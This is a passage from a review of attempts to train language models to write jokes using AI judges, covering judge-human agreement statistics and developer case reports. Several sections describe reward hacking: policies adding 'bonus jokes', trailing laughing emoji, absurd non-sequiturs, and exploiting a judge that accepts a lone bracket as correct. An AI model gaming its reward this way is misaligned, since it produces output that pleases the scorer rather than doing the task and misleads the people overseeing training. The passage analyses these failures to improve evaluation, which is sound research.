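They attribute O-GRPO's poor result to a training signal that mostly penalised weak jokes. But O-GRPO's formula gives every joke a positive weight, so it penalises none of them and trains the policy to imitate even the worst joke in the group, only less strongly. A variant that based the weights on rank alone gave about a third of the total weight to the 14 jokes that SFT had left out, and it did even worse. On 50 news headlines, SFT's rating was 1,145, O-GRPO's was 1,094 and the rank-based variant's was 955. Adding poor jokes back into the training data seems enough to explain these results. The results for these two methods don't show what happens when a judge scores fresh jokes from the policy, as in online DPO or ordinary GRPO.

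The judge also clearly preferred some styles of joke to others. Jokes by the neurotic persona won 63% of their comparisons, while those by the "wordsmith", who specialised in puns, won 35%. As a result, the wordsmith wrote 31% of the rejected jokes in the DPO data but only 5% of the preferred ones. In one case, the judge ranked 24 jokes about a headline saying that Denzel Washington no longer watches films. It put an anxious monologue of more than 80 words second and a 17-word joke that even he is tired of seeing himself on screen 23rd, though many readers might have preferred the shorter joke.

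### How often HumorGen's human raters agreed

Three master's students each judged 60 pairs of jokes from the trained models and their competitors. They were unanimous on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random, so on average two students agreed on about 54% of pairs. The formula for the accuracy ceiling gives a limit of 54% to 65% on how often even the best possible judge could match individual votes on these pairs.

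The Llama judge matched 52.4% of individual votes and 58.3% of majority decisions. The second figure is 35 pairs out of 60, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra describe it as well above chance. Together, the two figures imply that the judge was right on only about 9 of the 19 pairs on which the students were unanimous, where a judge with some ability to predict shared taste should do best.

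They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the judge and the students together, which they interpret as moderate agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the raters agreeing on little more than half of the pairs. If they coded each vote by the winning model's name, as Ajayi and Mitra did in *HumorRank*, raters choosing at random would get an alpha of nearly 0.4. The 71% agreement estimated for the *HumorRank* students may therefore also be too high.

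The results don't show that the judge is useless for separating good jokes from terrible ones, because there were only 60 pairs and most of them compared fairly good jokes. DPO's effect on human readers remains unknown, since only five of the pairs compared the SFT and DPO versions.

### Three case reports

Developers have also published informal experiments with this kind of training. These case reports include a few selected jokes and no systematic human ratings, but they describe what policies learned in more detail than most formal studies do.

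In a blog experiment that Larson cites as a precedent, a developer trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The developer first had GPT-4.1 rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and the policy kept repeating well-known jokes. When the developer switched to a rubric that also rewarded originality, the policy turned to absurd jokes and learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated highly. One with a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

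A third prompt asked for a humour rating that took originality into account. The reward rose steadily again, and the policy began writing about people whom the devil had cheated, for instance with a timeshare in hell. The developer restarted from an earlier version to avoid that theme, but the new jokes were absurd and vaguely profound, and the developer did not find them funny. In a follow-up, the policy got higher rewards for being less funny. The person who ran the follow-up found one of its leading jokes, about a dog who says he is "not a dog person", funnier than the earlier winners.

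A later variation used OpenAI's reinforcement learning interface to train o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 300 topics related to AI. The reward was a humour score multiplied by a relevance score, with a penalty for jokes over 270 characters. The reward rose only slightly over five passes through the topics. The model packed its jokes with references to the topic, which the developer attributed to the relevance prompt. The developer did not find the two published examples very funny. One is about AI rights and the other about machine ethics, but both include a toaster, and in both an AI or a laptop convenes a tribunal, issues an indictment and organises a union.

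Dantuluri's *Jokegen*, the most ambitious of the three, trained a version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 examples from sources such as Twitter, TikTok and university humour magazines, the model was rewarded according to a rubric. A smaller Qwen3 model scored each rubric item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The trained model's download page, *jokegen2-1t-rl* by sdan (Dantuluri's username), lists specificity, a turn, compression and commitment to the premise among the qualities scored.

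After a few hundred steps, the policy ended every sentence with laughing emoji because these raised its scores. Dantuluri added a rule that gave no credit to jokes with signs of laughter, hedging, explanations or phrases typical of AI. The published samples from the final model look different from standard chatbot jokes. In one, New York's subway is both the best and the worst transit system in the world because it goes to every neighbourhood. But Dantuluri selected the samples and did not publish a blind comparison with the model from before reinforcement learning. Dantuluri notes that an AI detector usually rates the model's text as 0% AI-written, but this is evidence of an unusual style rather than of humour.

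Two attempts to create preference data for the same project failed. The most-liked TikTok comments were often rows of laughing emoji, so likes were little help in learning how to write a joke. When GPT-4o-mini wrote "funny" and "unfunny" versions of the same material, the funny ones were long and manic, while the unfunny ones were often closer to real deadpan, so training on those pairs would have taught the policy the wrong preference.

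### Why one policy finds a trick and another doesn't

Laughter earned extra reward in both Larson's tests and Jokegen, but only the Jokegen policy is known to have learned to exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest a reason, based on mathematics problems judged by language models. They define a trick's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A flaw in the judge matters little if the policy rarely triggers it, as with unreachable wrong labels.

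The policy learned a trick in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main GRPO runs. The first trick it learned had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest rate of acceptance by the judge in only six. The researchers had planted the tricks in the fine-tuning data because the tricks were otherwise too rare to take hold, so the experiment is better evidence of which flaw a policy finds first than of how often it finds one.

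Larson's unfiltered symbols appeared at most 15 times in 16,000 replies, so their exposure was low. Jokegen's policy had just been trained on social media, where laughing emoji are common, which probably made the trick much easier to find.

In the same experiments, the more accurate of two judges was less safe to train against. It was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening bracket as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The accuracy figures did not reflect this weakness because ordinary answers contain few such strings.

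### Better prompts, more judges and rubrics

Readers of the GPT-4.1 experiment suggested that the prompt was at fault. One of them asked Claude 3.7 to be completely honest and told it to expect many jokes, some good and some bad. Claude's rating of one winning joke fell from 6 to 3 out of 10, and it gave sensible criticisms. Another reader got a 7 from Claude even though Claude recognised that the joke was disjointed. The original developer tried a range of prompts and could not reliably get any OpenAI model to rate the winning jokes below 7 or 8, even after telling it that non-sequiturs aren't funny. Lowering the score of one bad joke would also do little for training unless better jokes kept their higher scores, and nobody retrained the policy with an improved prompt to test this. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may respond better.

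Another suggestion was to average the scores of three different judges. As with votes by human readers, this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges with 65% accuracy and independent errors would reach 72% by majority vote. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) gives some reason to expect shared mistakes. It studied *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all overrated answers unrelated to the prompt, while people consistently found those answers unfunny. Qwen3-8B seems to have exploited much the same error with its absurd jokes, and averaging these three judges would not remove it.

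A stronger judge may help more than a larger panel. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge learned to write long replies, repeat earlier lines and offer several alternative responses in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits, but new ones replaced them. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. A strong judge that isn't used in training therefore seems useful for detecting reward hacking. Claude might not be safe as the training judge, however, since a policy trained on its scores could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

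Rubrics have the most practical support, because Dantuluri's extra rule apparently stopped the emoji and the samples are at least distinctive. The evidence that rubrics make jokes funnier is weak. Specificity was one of Jokegen's desired qualities, and rewarding it in the o4-mini experiment produced overloaded lists of references. As with the rubrics for stories, a policy can meet a criterion without achieving what it was meant to encourage. Jokegen's training data, style and rubric also changed during development, so it is unclear from the samples which change helped.

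Any of these judges could be tested against human preferences with little effort. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* released about 2,500 human comparisons of jokes, enough to measure a judge's accuracy on such jokes to within about 2 percentage points. A team would also need to add "Haha!", bonus jokes and anything else its policy habitually adds to some of the jokes, then check whether the judge's scores rise.
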